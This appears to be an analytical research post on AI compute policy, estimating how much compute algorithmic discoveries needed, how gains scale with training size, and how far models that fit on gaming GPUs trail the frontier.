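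A paper about that record might report a few dozen runs, in which case Barnett's method would count less than 1% of the work. One RTX 4090 would take about 19 years to do all of the work at the speeds above. Human researchers probably waste less computing power than agents running on idle chips, which have little reason to save it. Nobody has measured how much less the researchers waste, and Barnett suggests asking them.

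His count also misses many of the tests that come after a discovery. Companies want to see an idea work on a large model before relying on it, and only some of the papers in the catalogue include such a test. Fill-in-the-middle, which teaches a model to fill gaps in a text, took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP in the original paper, and DeepSeek then used another 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to check it.

Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, was first developed with much less computing power. It came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, where participants use eight H100s. Because a small run can't show whether a gain grows or shrinks with model size, other researchers had to show that Muon helped on much larger models before the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it.

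The catalogue includes no secret work from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose researchers have some of the largest clusters. It also covers only pretraining. When Barnett wrote, later stages of training generally used much less compute, so experiments on them may have used less too. He warned that this might change as companies spent more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

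These gaps are based on how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. FlashAttention produces the same result as the slower calculation it replaces, so in principle its inventors could have checked it without training whole models. That might have cut their three months on a gaming card to days. Barnett also found that people with faster hardware ran bigger experiments, as we'd expect if they used some of that compute simply because they had it. Under a cap, they could test smaller models, stop unpromising runs early or run a few chips for longer.

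Careful experiment design can save more computing power. Two training runs with the same method end slightly differently because each starts from different random numbers, so researchers repeat runs to tell a real improvement from luck. In the tests for Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, some AI agents worked out that they could start two methods from the same random numbers and compare them directly, which let them detect smaller differences with the same computing power. The stronger agents also repeated a borderline result three times before deciding whether to do the full eight runs.

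Savings like these might reduce the compute needed for a discovery several times over. But if failed experiments use even ten times as much compute as the published ones, they outweigh the savings, and a strict cap would have blocked more than half of the discoveries in the catalogue. I think failed experiments would probably make that difference only for the expensive discoveries. Byte-pair encoding would take only a few days on eight H100s even if it needed a hundred times the published compute.

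### Rising requirements and the projection for 2028

The "about half" figure is an average over innovations from 2014 to 2024, and the later ones used far more compute. Barnett excluded innovations that used negligible operations and found that the number of operations behind an innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of about 2.1. Computing speed per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more.

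Seven of the catalogue's eight innovations from 2024 used at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take one RTX 4090 25 years at full speed. A compute cap that permitted half of the whole catalogue would therefore have stopped most of the 2024 innovations, unless their developers had found ways to test them with less compute.

Barnett projects that, if the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, which those chips could do in a little over three weeks at half their maximum speed. He thinks caps at these levels might slow algorithmic progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. None of the innovations in his catalogue with known hardware figures used as many as 1,000 H100s.

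The projection is rough. Barnett's 95% range for hardware growth is 1.4 to 2.8 times a year, and over four years the two ends differ by a factor of about 13. The projection also extends a trend from a period when chips were plentiful. If researchers used more compute because easy ideas are running out and new ones only show up in large experiments, a restriction on experiment compute would work better in 2028 than it would have in 2018. If they used more only because they had it, a restriction might work no better.

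### AI agents that experiment on one GPU

Some recent projects go against the trend towards larger experiments. In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) set up an AI agent to do research on a single GPU. The agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better than before. It can do about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. The default model has roughly 50 million parameters, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026).

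Karpathy tested the code on an H100. The developer jsegov (2026) adapted it for gaming PCs in *autoresearch-win-rtx* and tested that version on an RTX 3080 with 10 gigabytes of memory. The five-minute limit stays the same, but an RTX 4090 would need about an hour to do the arithmetic an H100 does in five minutes. For smaller machines, Karpathy recommends a smaller model and a dataset of simple short stories, which jsegov's version uses by default. The owner of a gaming card can therefore run as many experiments a night as someone with an H100, but on models even further from the frontier.

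At least some of what these agents find works on larger models. Karpathy ran a private version of autoresearch on a 12-layer model and applied the improvements it found to a 24-layer model. Nanochat's records show that the time eight H100s needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A month earlier, though, he had found that the amount of data per training step that suited the 12-layer model was too small for a 26-layer one, and he had to experiment on the larger model to correct it.

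Results also vary between set-ups. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a single autoresearch agent found no improvement in 100 five-minute experiments on an H100. A team of agents that pursued several directions at once ran 93 experiments, less than eight hours of training, and accepted seven as improvements. Most of the seven adjusted existing parts, such as the order of two steps or the final learning rate, and one only remeasured the starting point to allow for random noise.

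*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports critics' argument that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered AutoML, an older set of methods for automatically searching for better model designs. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker because his agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. He expects frontier laboratories to have many agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Under that plan, a laboratory could search for ideas on small GPUs but would still need a large cluster to find out which ones work at larger scales.

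The agents have been better at combining known ideas than at inventing new ones. When Prime Intellect required its two agents to try only novel ideas, they couldn't improve on the baseline. In its later tests, 18 AI models made 153 attempts at the speedrun, each with eight H200s for up to eight days and no internet access. The best attempt closed 82% of the gap between the starting method and the human record, but none produced a fundamentally new method. Recombination is still useful, since human participants made much of their own progress in the contest that way.

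A count of "one GPU" also leaves out the hardware that runs the agent. In *RSI-Master* (2026), agents have one H100 and 12 hours to improve a 4-billion-parameter model, but they can also use larger models over the internet, at up to two million tokens (pieces of words) a minute. A government that closed its own data centres to AI research would cut off the domestic supply of such help, but the foreign supply would be harder to stop. Both of the larger models available to those agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, are Chinese.

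## Experiments on whether better methods need large computers

Barnett's catalogue records how much compute went into each discovery, but not how much compute the discovery saves. A method that someone can test on one graphics card might save a large developer 1% of its training compute or 99%. The saving can also depend on the size of the training run. If the largest savings appear only in the largest runs, people who find methods on gaming GPUs will mostly be helping developers with data centres.

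### How to measure what a method is worth

Researchers express the value of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means that the new method needs half as much compute as the old one to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new one reaches it with C/f(C).

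If f(C) is the same at every C, researchers can measure how much a method helps a huge model by testing it on a tiny one. If f(C) rises with C, the tiny test underestimates the benefit at larger scales. A new method can even be worse than the old one in small runs (f(C) below 1) and better in large runs (f(C) above 1).

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might give a gain of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. An RTX 4090 at full speed would take two weeks to do the smaller run, and its owner could easily mistake a gain of 1.1 for luck.

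### The search for a 22,000-fold gain

In 2024, Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and estimated that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team, most of them at MIT, ran experiments to try to explain this figure. They took a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error on unseen text.

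The largest gain from a single replacement was equivalent to using 1.87 times as much compute. It came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. Replacing an older method of adjusting parameters with AdamW, now a standard one, gave a factor of 1.67. A newer way of marking word positions gave 1.44, a newer activation function gave 1.17, and changes to the learning-rate schedule gave less than 5%.

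These gains also overlap. Multiplying them together, including the step from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gives a total gain of a factor of 21.7, but a direct comparison of the modern Transformer with an LSTM gave only 7.9. The team attributes the difference to older components working better with other older components, just as a Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Swapping one component at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributes.

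Some improvements are hard to test on a small model, so the team used estimates from other studies of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. These bring the total to 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

The estimate of 22,000 may be too high, which would explain part of the shortfall. Whitfill argued in a separate 2025 note that efficiency and compute rose together in the historical data, and that correcting for this might lower the estimate about tenfold. Even then, small models would show only about a thirtieth of the corrected gain.

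### The Transformer gains more from large runs

An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it, while a Transformer compares all the pieces of a passage with one another at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs in many sizes, from 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and from 1.6 to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They then fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

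L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text, and 1.9 is the team's estimate of the error that no model can remove. The exponent α, which was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, determines how quickly the rest of the error falls as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives f(C) proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. So each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 3.6.

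The advantage was 7.9-fold at the error level of the component tests, 29-fold at a lower error that takes an LSTM roughly a hundred times as much compute, and about 77-fold at the compute that notable models used in 2017. All three comparisons use the same designs and differ only in the size of the run.

The team found no such growth for the smaller changes. A modern Transformer improved at almost the same rate as one with 2017-style components, and switching from an old method for adjusting parameters to a new one also made little difference to the rate.

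Gundlach and colleagues calculated one other gain that grows with compute, without running experiments for it. Developers have to divide their compute between a larger model and more text. Researchers at OpenAI recommended in 2020 that most of any increase should go into the model, but in 2022 a DeepMind team found that the two should grow in equal proportion. By Gundlach's calculation, this correction gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that nobody corrected the mistake earlier because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs. A researcher with a gaming GPU would have been unlikely to notice the mistake or to gain much from correcting it.

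At a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the curves give a factor of 352 for the change from LSTMs to early Transformers. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the corrected division of compute and 2.6 for everything else gives a total of about 3,360. This is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, but much closer to it than 76 is.

The 3,360 figure relies on extrapolating from the team's largest Transformer run to the 2023 budget, which is 65,000 times larger. That run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and an RTX 4090 could do it in 40 minutes. If the difference between the two exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM might also improve faster with careful tuning, and hardly anyone has studied how to tune a large one.

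The figure of 77 is more reliable because it needs a much shorter extrapolation, and because Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated 60 for the same change using a different method.

### Methods that help small models and methods that don't

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides new methods into "compute-independent" advances, which help at every scale, and "compute-dependent" advances, which help mainly in large runs. The team sorted well-known methods by reading the original papers, then tested some of the methods.

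They count the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimate that it reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, based on the translation results in the paper that introduced it. The best earlier system for English to German took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a Transformer did better with 3.3 × 10¹⁸. For English to French, a larger Transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and roughly matched a combination of older models that had taken fifty times as much.

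The experiments used versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full training run. The gain from a change is the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given error, divided by the number the changed model needed.

| Method | Kind | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
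| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention scores about 1 because the gain counts steps and not minutes. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes.

The results fit the two labels only loosely. The combined gain of the "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, though f(C) should be constant for such methods. The "dependent" methods never beat the baseline. Their rise towards 1 is consistent with a benefit in larger models, but two model sizes are too few to establish one. Multi-query attention mainly saves memory when a finished model runs, and sparse attention mainly helps with very long texts, so training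 error was unlikely to show the main benefit of either.

The two teams still agree that most individual improvements save less than half the compute in small models. Both also consider the Transformer the most important advance and find that it helps more as runs get larger.

The two teams draw different lessons for policy. Sanderson and colleagues emphasise that models would keep improving even if all hardware stayed as it is, while Gundlach's team emphasises that limits on compute may slow the improvement of methods substantially. I don't see much conflict between these. A 3.5-fold gain on fixed hardware is real progress, but the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1 times a year, so a developer who can keep buying chips gains more than that in a year.

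### Who gains from an idea found on eight GPUs

The Transformer's inventors worked on eight GPUs that were together about as fast as one RTX 4090, which was enough to show that the design was good. Its advantage was already 20-fold or more in runs that would take an RTX 4090 between 11 hours and three days. The advantage grew with scale, from a factor of eight for toy models to several hundred for a developer with a 2023 budget, if the extrapolation is right, so people with large computers got most of the benefit.

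This puts a country that slows down alone at a disadvantage. If a researcher there publishes the next idea of this kind, her country's restriction means she can only use it to improve small models somewhat, while a laboratory abroad can use it in a training run thousands of times larger and gain far more.

Sparse attention roughly doubled the compute that the 50-million-parameter model needed, so a researcher with only a gaming card would probably have dropped it. Gundlach and colleagues think there may be algorithms that make small models worse and large ones better. A country's researchers would miss these under a strict limit on experiment compute. Nobody knows how many there are, partly because people rarely publish ideas that failed in a small test.

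Researchers with little hardware can partly get around this by testing an idea at several small sizes and measuring the slope, or how quickly error falls with scale. Gundlach's team ran its final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an old data-centre chip, and saw that the Transformer's error fell faster than the LSTM's. Someone with a good gaming card could do the same for a new idea. But the team already knew which design had won. Without that knowledge, a modest error in the slope makes a prediction of the gain at large scale almost useless, as the range from 485 to 35,860 shows. A researcher can use the slope to judge that an idea deserves a bigger test, but she then needs access to a bigger computer.

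The NanoGPT speedrun is evidence that small-scale progress can be fast when people work at it. Participants reduced the training time on eight H100s from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, according to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*. Training became 31 times faster in under two years, or about 6.5 times faster each year. Some of the speedup came from making better use of those particular chips, and participants tune everything to a single target, so the speedrun probably overstates how fast small models are improving in general.

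### When one gaming card could do a frontier training run

Better methods also reduce the hardware needed to match an existing level of capability. Barnett's figures imply that training a frontier model in 2025 took up to 10²⁶ FLOP. An RTX 4090 running at full speed performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one card about 38,000 years.

If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of r each year, the card can do the run within a year once r^t reaches 38,000, so the wait is:

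t = log(38,000) / log(r)

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. The table adds a middle value of 10. It also includes a machine with eight H100s, which is as fast as about 95 of the gaming cards.

| Annual fall in compute needed | One RTX 4090, full speed | One RTX 4090, half speed | Eight H100s, full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9.6 years | 10.2 years | 5.5 years |
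| 10 times | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 2.6 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |

The training itself then takes another year. Halving the card's speed barely matters, but the choice of r changes the answer by seven years.

The low estimate matches the work of Ho and colleagues, who measured how well models predict text. The high one comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which looks at how quickly later developers match a capability that others reached first. One commenter objected that the same method gives individual results from 1.15 to more than 19,000, and suggested separate estimates for catching up with the strongest developers and with weaker ones. Relying on the estimate of 60 would be unwise. Catching up is still the right thing to measure for this question, and it may well be faster than advancing the frontier, because a latecomer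 can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models.

All these estimates come from a period when developers had more compute every year. Gundlach's team suspects that much of the apparent progress over time comes from the Transformer's advantage growing as training runs get larger. In their example, developers add mixture of experts to a Transformer once and then only increase the training compute each year. Efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all after the initial doubling when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Davidson thinks AI companies mostly avoid this error because they probably compare new methods with recent ones every few months. The historical estimates are more prone to it because they span many years.

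Progress may also slow as the required run shrinks. Each new method starts from the smaller amount of compute needed after the previous one, so its gain is f at that amount. Suppose every future method followed Davidson's invented pattern, in which the gain rises steadily from 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 4 at 10²⁵ and keeps rising beyond that. The first method would shrink the 10²⁶ run about fivefold, but the eleventh would shrink the remaining run by a factor of only about 1.65. Developers would need all eleven methods to reach a run that one card could finish in a year, compared with seven if every method gave a fivefold gain.

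In the very small models that Gundlach's team tested, efficiency improved less than a hundredfold in eleven years, or by a factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, the wait would be over 25 years. That is probably too long, since an RTX 4090 running for a year provides more than ten thousand times the compute of the team's largest run. A wait between that and the one in the table's middle row seems more plausible to me than either.

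The calculation also leaves out the card's memory limit. A year of compute on the card would train a model of about 4.7 billion parameters at 20 pieces of text per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind's correction implies. But the card can hold only about 1.5 billion parameters with the standard training method. Its owner could train a smaller model on more text, though that would use the compute somewhat less efficiently.

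Frontier models keep improving while the card catches up with a 2025 model. If frontier compute continued to grow by a factor of 4.1 a year, the largest runs would be about 650 times bigger after 4.6 years, and their developers would have the same better methods. One of today's cards would then be about 25 million times too slow for a frontier run, compared with 38,000 times at the start. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before.

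Gaming GPUs therefore don't threaten a rival's lead, but they matter if some fixed level of capability is dangerous however advanced the frontier is, which is Barnett's concern. He thinks regulating compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He also thinks a government that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well.

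### The faster fall in pretraining loss

New data from OpenAI suggest that the old rates may be out of date. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which is the same kind of prediction error as L above, measured before any later training. A model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its score is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would score 0.69.

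Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores, using OpenAI's own code as the test text, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

If error follows a curve like the one Gundlach's team fitted, each further reduction requires multiplying compute by a larger factor than the last. The logarithm of effective compute would then have to be growing more than seven times as fast.

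But the old rate was unusually slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, when most of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused compute took effect together. Spread evenly over the four years, the whole fall is about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the old rate and a third of the new one. gw's explanation seems at least as likely to me as a sudden change in the speed of research.

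The measurement also has problems. OpenAI used a small sample of text, and a change in how its models split text into pieces may have affected the older scores. Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the score leaves out reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. Two broader indexes of capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models benefit from producing longer outputs.

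For a slowdown, it matters whether the fall came from larger runs or better methods. A compute cap would have prevented larger runs, but better methods could eventually shorten the waits in the table if they also work in small runs and somebody outside OpenAI learns them. One METR employee, speaking personally, thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. OpenAI's chart can't separate the effects of larger runs and better methods because it plots the scores against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see them plotted against training FLOP instead.

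## What gaming GPUs can run and train today

A gaming GPU can run models that it is far too slow to train. In August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that fits on an RTX 5090 when compressed. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, developers have recently trained language models on 20 times as much text per parameter as DeepMind recommended in 2022. At that ratio, training a model of this size would take about 1.75 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 265 years on one RTX 5090 running at full speed.

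### How far a gaming card trails the frontier

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for a model that fits on the best gaming card to match the best model anywhere. They began with the card's memory:

memory needed = parameters + cache + overhead

An RTX 4090 can hold a model with about 27 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090 can hold one with about 40 billion. These estimates assume 0.54 bytes of memory for each compressed parameter, 6.6 gigabytes for the cache, and 2 gigabytes for overhead. The cache holds intermediate results for the text the model is working on, assumed here to be about 8,000 tokens.

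They then picked the best open-weight models under the limit at each date and fitted a straight line to their scores over time. They fitted a second line to the scores of the best models of any kind. The lag is the average distance in time between the two lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
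| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

In a typical case, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024.

Epoch AI summarises the results as a lag of 6 to 12 months. The Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the three shorter lags partly measure the same thing. The LM Arena lag is the longest, but it was shrinking because the small models gained 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

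Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Such tuning may have affected some of Epoch's own data. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, just above the 60% of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it scored 52% on MMLU-Pro, compared with Claude's 77%. Tuning would explain this, but the model may also reason well and be too small to store many facts.

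The memory limit is also too high for models that reason at length before answering. Their outputs can average 20,000 tokens, and the cache for that much text takes about 15 gigabytes. This lowers the limit on an RTX 5090 from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion by Epoch AI's formula. Developers can shrink the cache, so the true limit for a recent model is probably between those two figures.

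### Whether the lag has held in 2026

Epoch AI lists no newer version of this comparison, but other data allow a few rough checks.

The first uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. Most of those models are far too big for a gaming card. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters does fit, and it scored 144.9 in February 2026. The frontier passed that level around April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3, so the lag was about ten months. Given the margin of error on the Qwen score, the lag could be anywhere from three months to just over a year.

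The Intelligence Index gives shorter lags. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium setting, and that Google's Gemma 4 31B matched it at its low setting. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Alibaba released its model on 24 February 2026, according to LLM Stats' *GPT-5.4 vs Qwen3.5-27B Comparison* (2026), and Google released its model in April. Both lags would be longer if the comparison used GPT-5 at its strongest setting.

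Then came Qwen3.8 27B. It scored 52, as Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted with some astonishment, one point below two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. On a nearly identical version of the index, GPT-5.4 had reached about 51 in March, judging by the comparison of yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

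| Model that fits on an RTX 5090 | Released | Frontier model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (35 billion) | February 2026 | o3, April 2025 | 10 months |
| Qwen3.5 27B | February 2026 | GPT-5 (medium), August 2025 | 6.5 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | GPT-5 (low), August 2025 | 8 months |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5 months |

The five-month figure soon looked too optimistic. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to harder tests and kept more of the test material private, which it expected would lead laboratories to game the tests less. Every model's score fell. Qwen3.8 27B had tied at 52 with GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, but on the new tests it scored 34 and Luna scored 37, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Luna*. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47, and the top models in Artificial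 Analysis' announcement of the new version scored 53.

Converting the new scores into months would require testing the frontier models of early 2026 in the same way. The three-point loss against Luna is also small, and harder tests could produce it even if Alibaba had done no tuning. Still, the loss is a reason to trust the five-month lag less than the longer lags in the table.

The lag is shortest on the day a good small model is released, and it grows until the next one appears. By November 2026, the best open model of 4 to 40 billion parameters in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* was Nanbeige4.3-33B. It scored 306 on a newer index, only three points above Qwen3.8 27B. By then, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released stronger models. So the lag has stayed roughly within 6 to 12 months, near 6 on public benchmarks and probably closer to 12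 in practical work.

Most gamers can't run even these models. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen models take about 17 gigabytes when compressed, and many gaming cards have 8 or 12. Smaller models can fit on these cards. K2 Horizon 7B would need about 4 gigabytes for its parameters, and it scored 263 on the same index, slightly above an earlier Alibaba model five times its size.

### What one card can deliver in a day

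Benchmark scores don't measure how fast a card runs a model. The card has to read all the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. An RTX 5090 reads 1,792 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 107 tokens per second for one user with a 16.8-gigabyte model. At that speed, one card working on one question at a time would take about three weeks to generate the 198 million tokens that Qwen3.8 27B generated in Artificial Analysis' tests.

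If AI agents carried on research at home during a slowdown, the card's speed would limit how much they could do. At 107 tokens per second, it produces about 9 million tokens a day. Companies that host Qwen3.8 27B charge about $3 per million, so a day's output is worth about $28. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of much better AI a day. A card that serves several agents at once can produce several times more tokens, because each pass through its memory serves all of them. Even so, a home researcher would have far less AI help than someone at a leading laboratory.

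Help from a weaker model can still be useful. In the LessWrong discussion *how far behind are open models*, a programmer with access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes chooses Qwen3.6 27B instead, because it does much of the boring work but needs enough supervision that the programmer keeps understanding the code.

### Why the strongest open models do not fit

Alibaba also released a version of Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters, which scored 40 on the harder index, compared with 34 for the small version. At 0.54 bytes each, its parameters take up 1.3 terabytes. Holding them would require 41 RTX 5090s, with no room left for the cache, and those GPUs would cost about $270,000 at late-2026 prices.

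The large version is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 95 billion of its parameters for any one token. This reduces the arithmetic but barely reduces the memory needed, because the next token may use different parameters. The owner of a single card could keep the model in the computer's ordinary memory and copy the parameters for each token to the card. Copying about 51 gigabytes per token over PCIe would take around 0.8 seconds, so an answer of 50,000 tokens, including reasoning, would take eleven hours. The computer would also need 1.3 terabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a normal gaming PC has.

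Stronger compression also gets around the limit, but it makes answers worse. Epoch AI thinks accepting such compromises would only modestly shorten the lag it measured.

Large models keep an advantage mainly in factual knowledge. On a test of this knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5 27B a score of −42, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 −30 and GPT-5 −10. Qwen3.5 27B did better than GPT-5 (medium) on agentic tests. More reasoning can't supply a fact the model never stored, but a user could give a small model a search engine to look facts up.

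In other areas, a small model can overtake a large one within months. Alibaba reported that Qwen3.6-27B beat that same 397-billion-parameter model on all the major coding benchmarks. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, noted that the small model takes up 55.6 gigabytes and the large one 807, and he ran a 16.8-gigabyte compressed version of the small one. Alibaba chose the benchmarks, so Epoch AI's warning applies here too, and the gain in everyday programming may be smaller.

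### Gaming cards have become more expensive

Over the long run, computing speed per dollar has improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year, the figure Barnett used in his study of past discoveries. People often assume that hardware will keep getting cheaper and that hobbyists will soon be able to afford anything a laboratory can afford today.

The RTX 5090, by contrast, has become more expensive. Epoch AI described it as costing under $2,500 in August 2025, but by November 2026 it cost 3.3 times its launch price.

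A buyer now gets 30% as much computing speed per dollar as at the launch in January 2025. If the long-run trend of 1.3-fold growth a year had continued for the 22 months since then, the buyer would get 162%. At that rate, speed per dollar would take about four and a half years to return to its launch level.

The memory shortage of 2026 is probably the main cause of the RTX 5090's price rise. AI data centres are competing for memory chips, and each card needs 32 gigabytes. Demand from people who want the card for AI would also push up its price, and the shop price doesn't show how much each cause contributed. The RTX 5090 is also a poor guide to the whole market, because cards with 8 gigabytes need much less memory and their prices may have risen less.

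Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. He attributes this to a combination of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. He measured what companies charge for running models, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to a gaming GPU at home.

The improvement in open models is clearer when memory is held constant. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best open model it could run went from 10 to 47 on the Intelligence Index. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, which reads too much into an index, but the improvement is large and did not come from added memory. Google's Gemma models, which are a suitable size for a gaming card, improved similarly,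 from 10 for Gemma 3 in March 2025 to 39 for Gemma 4 about a year later.

High prices will therefore mean that fewer people buy a card for AI and that assembling hundreds of cards for training costs more. They don't affect the cards already in people's homes, which can run better models every few months at no extra cost.

### How much computing power gamers own

There is no public register of gaming cards in use, so any total depends on assumptions. If shops sell 30 million desktop cards a year and people keep each one for five years, 150 million would be in use. The average card might be a fifth as fast as an RTX 5090, because most buyers choose something cheaper and many cards are old. An H100 is 4.7 times as fast as an RTX 5090, so all the gaming cards together would equal about 6.4 million H100s.

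That is about a third of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for the world's AI chips. Both assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so gamers could own anywhere from 8% to about 125% as much computing power as the AI industry.

The gamers' share is probably falling fast, whichever number is right. AI capacity grows about 2.5 times a year. If card sales stay level and new cards keep improving at the long-run rate of 1.3 times a year, the gamers' share roughly halves every year.

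Only a small part of this hardware could ever work on one project. If 1% of owners joined and ran their cards half the time, they would supply the equivalent of 32,000 H100s. The largest data centres at the end of 2025 held about 300,000, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

### Training one model over the internet

A single RTX 5090 can train a model about as good as GPT-2. Eight H100s now need 1.8 hours to do this, so one 5090 would need almost three days if it ran at the same fraction of its rated speed. Much larger models need more cards, and decentralised training is an attempt to train one model on cards in different places.

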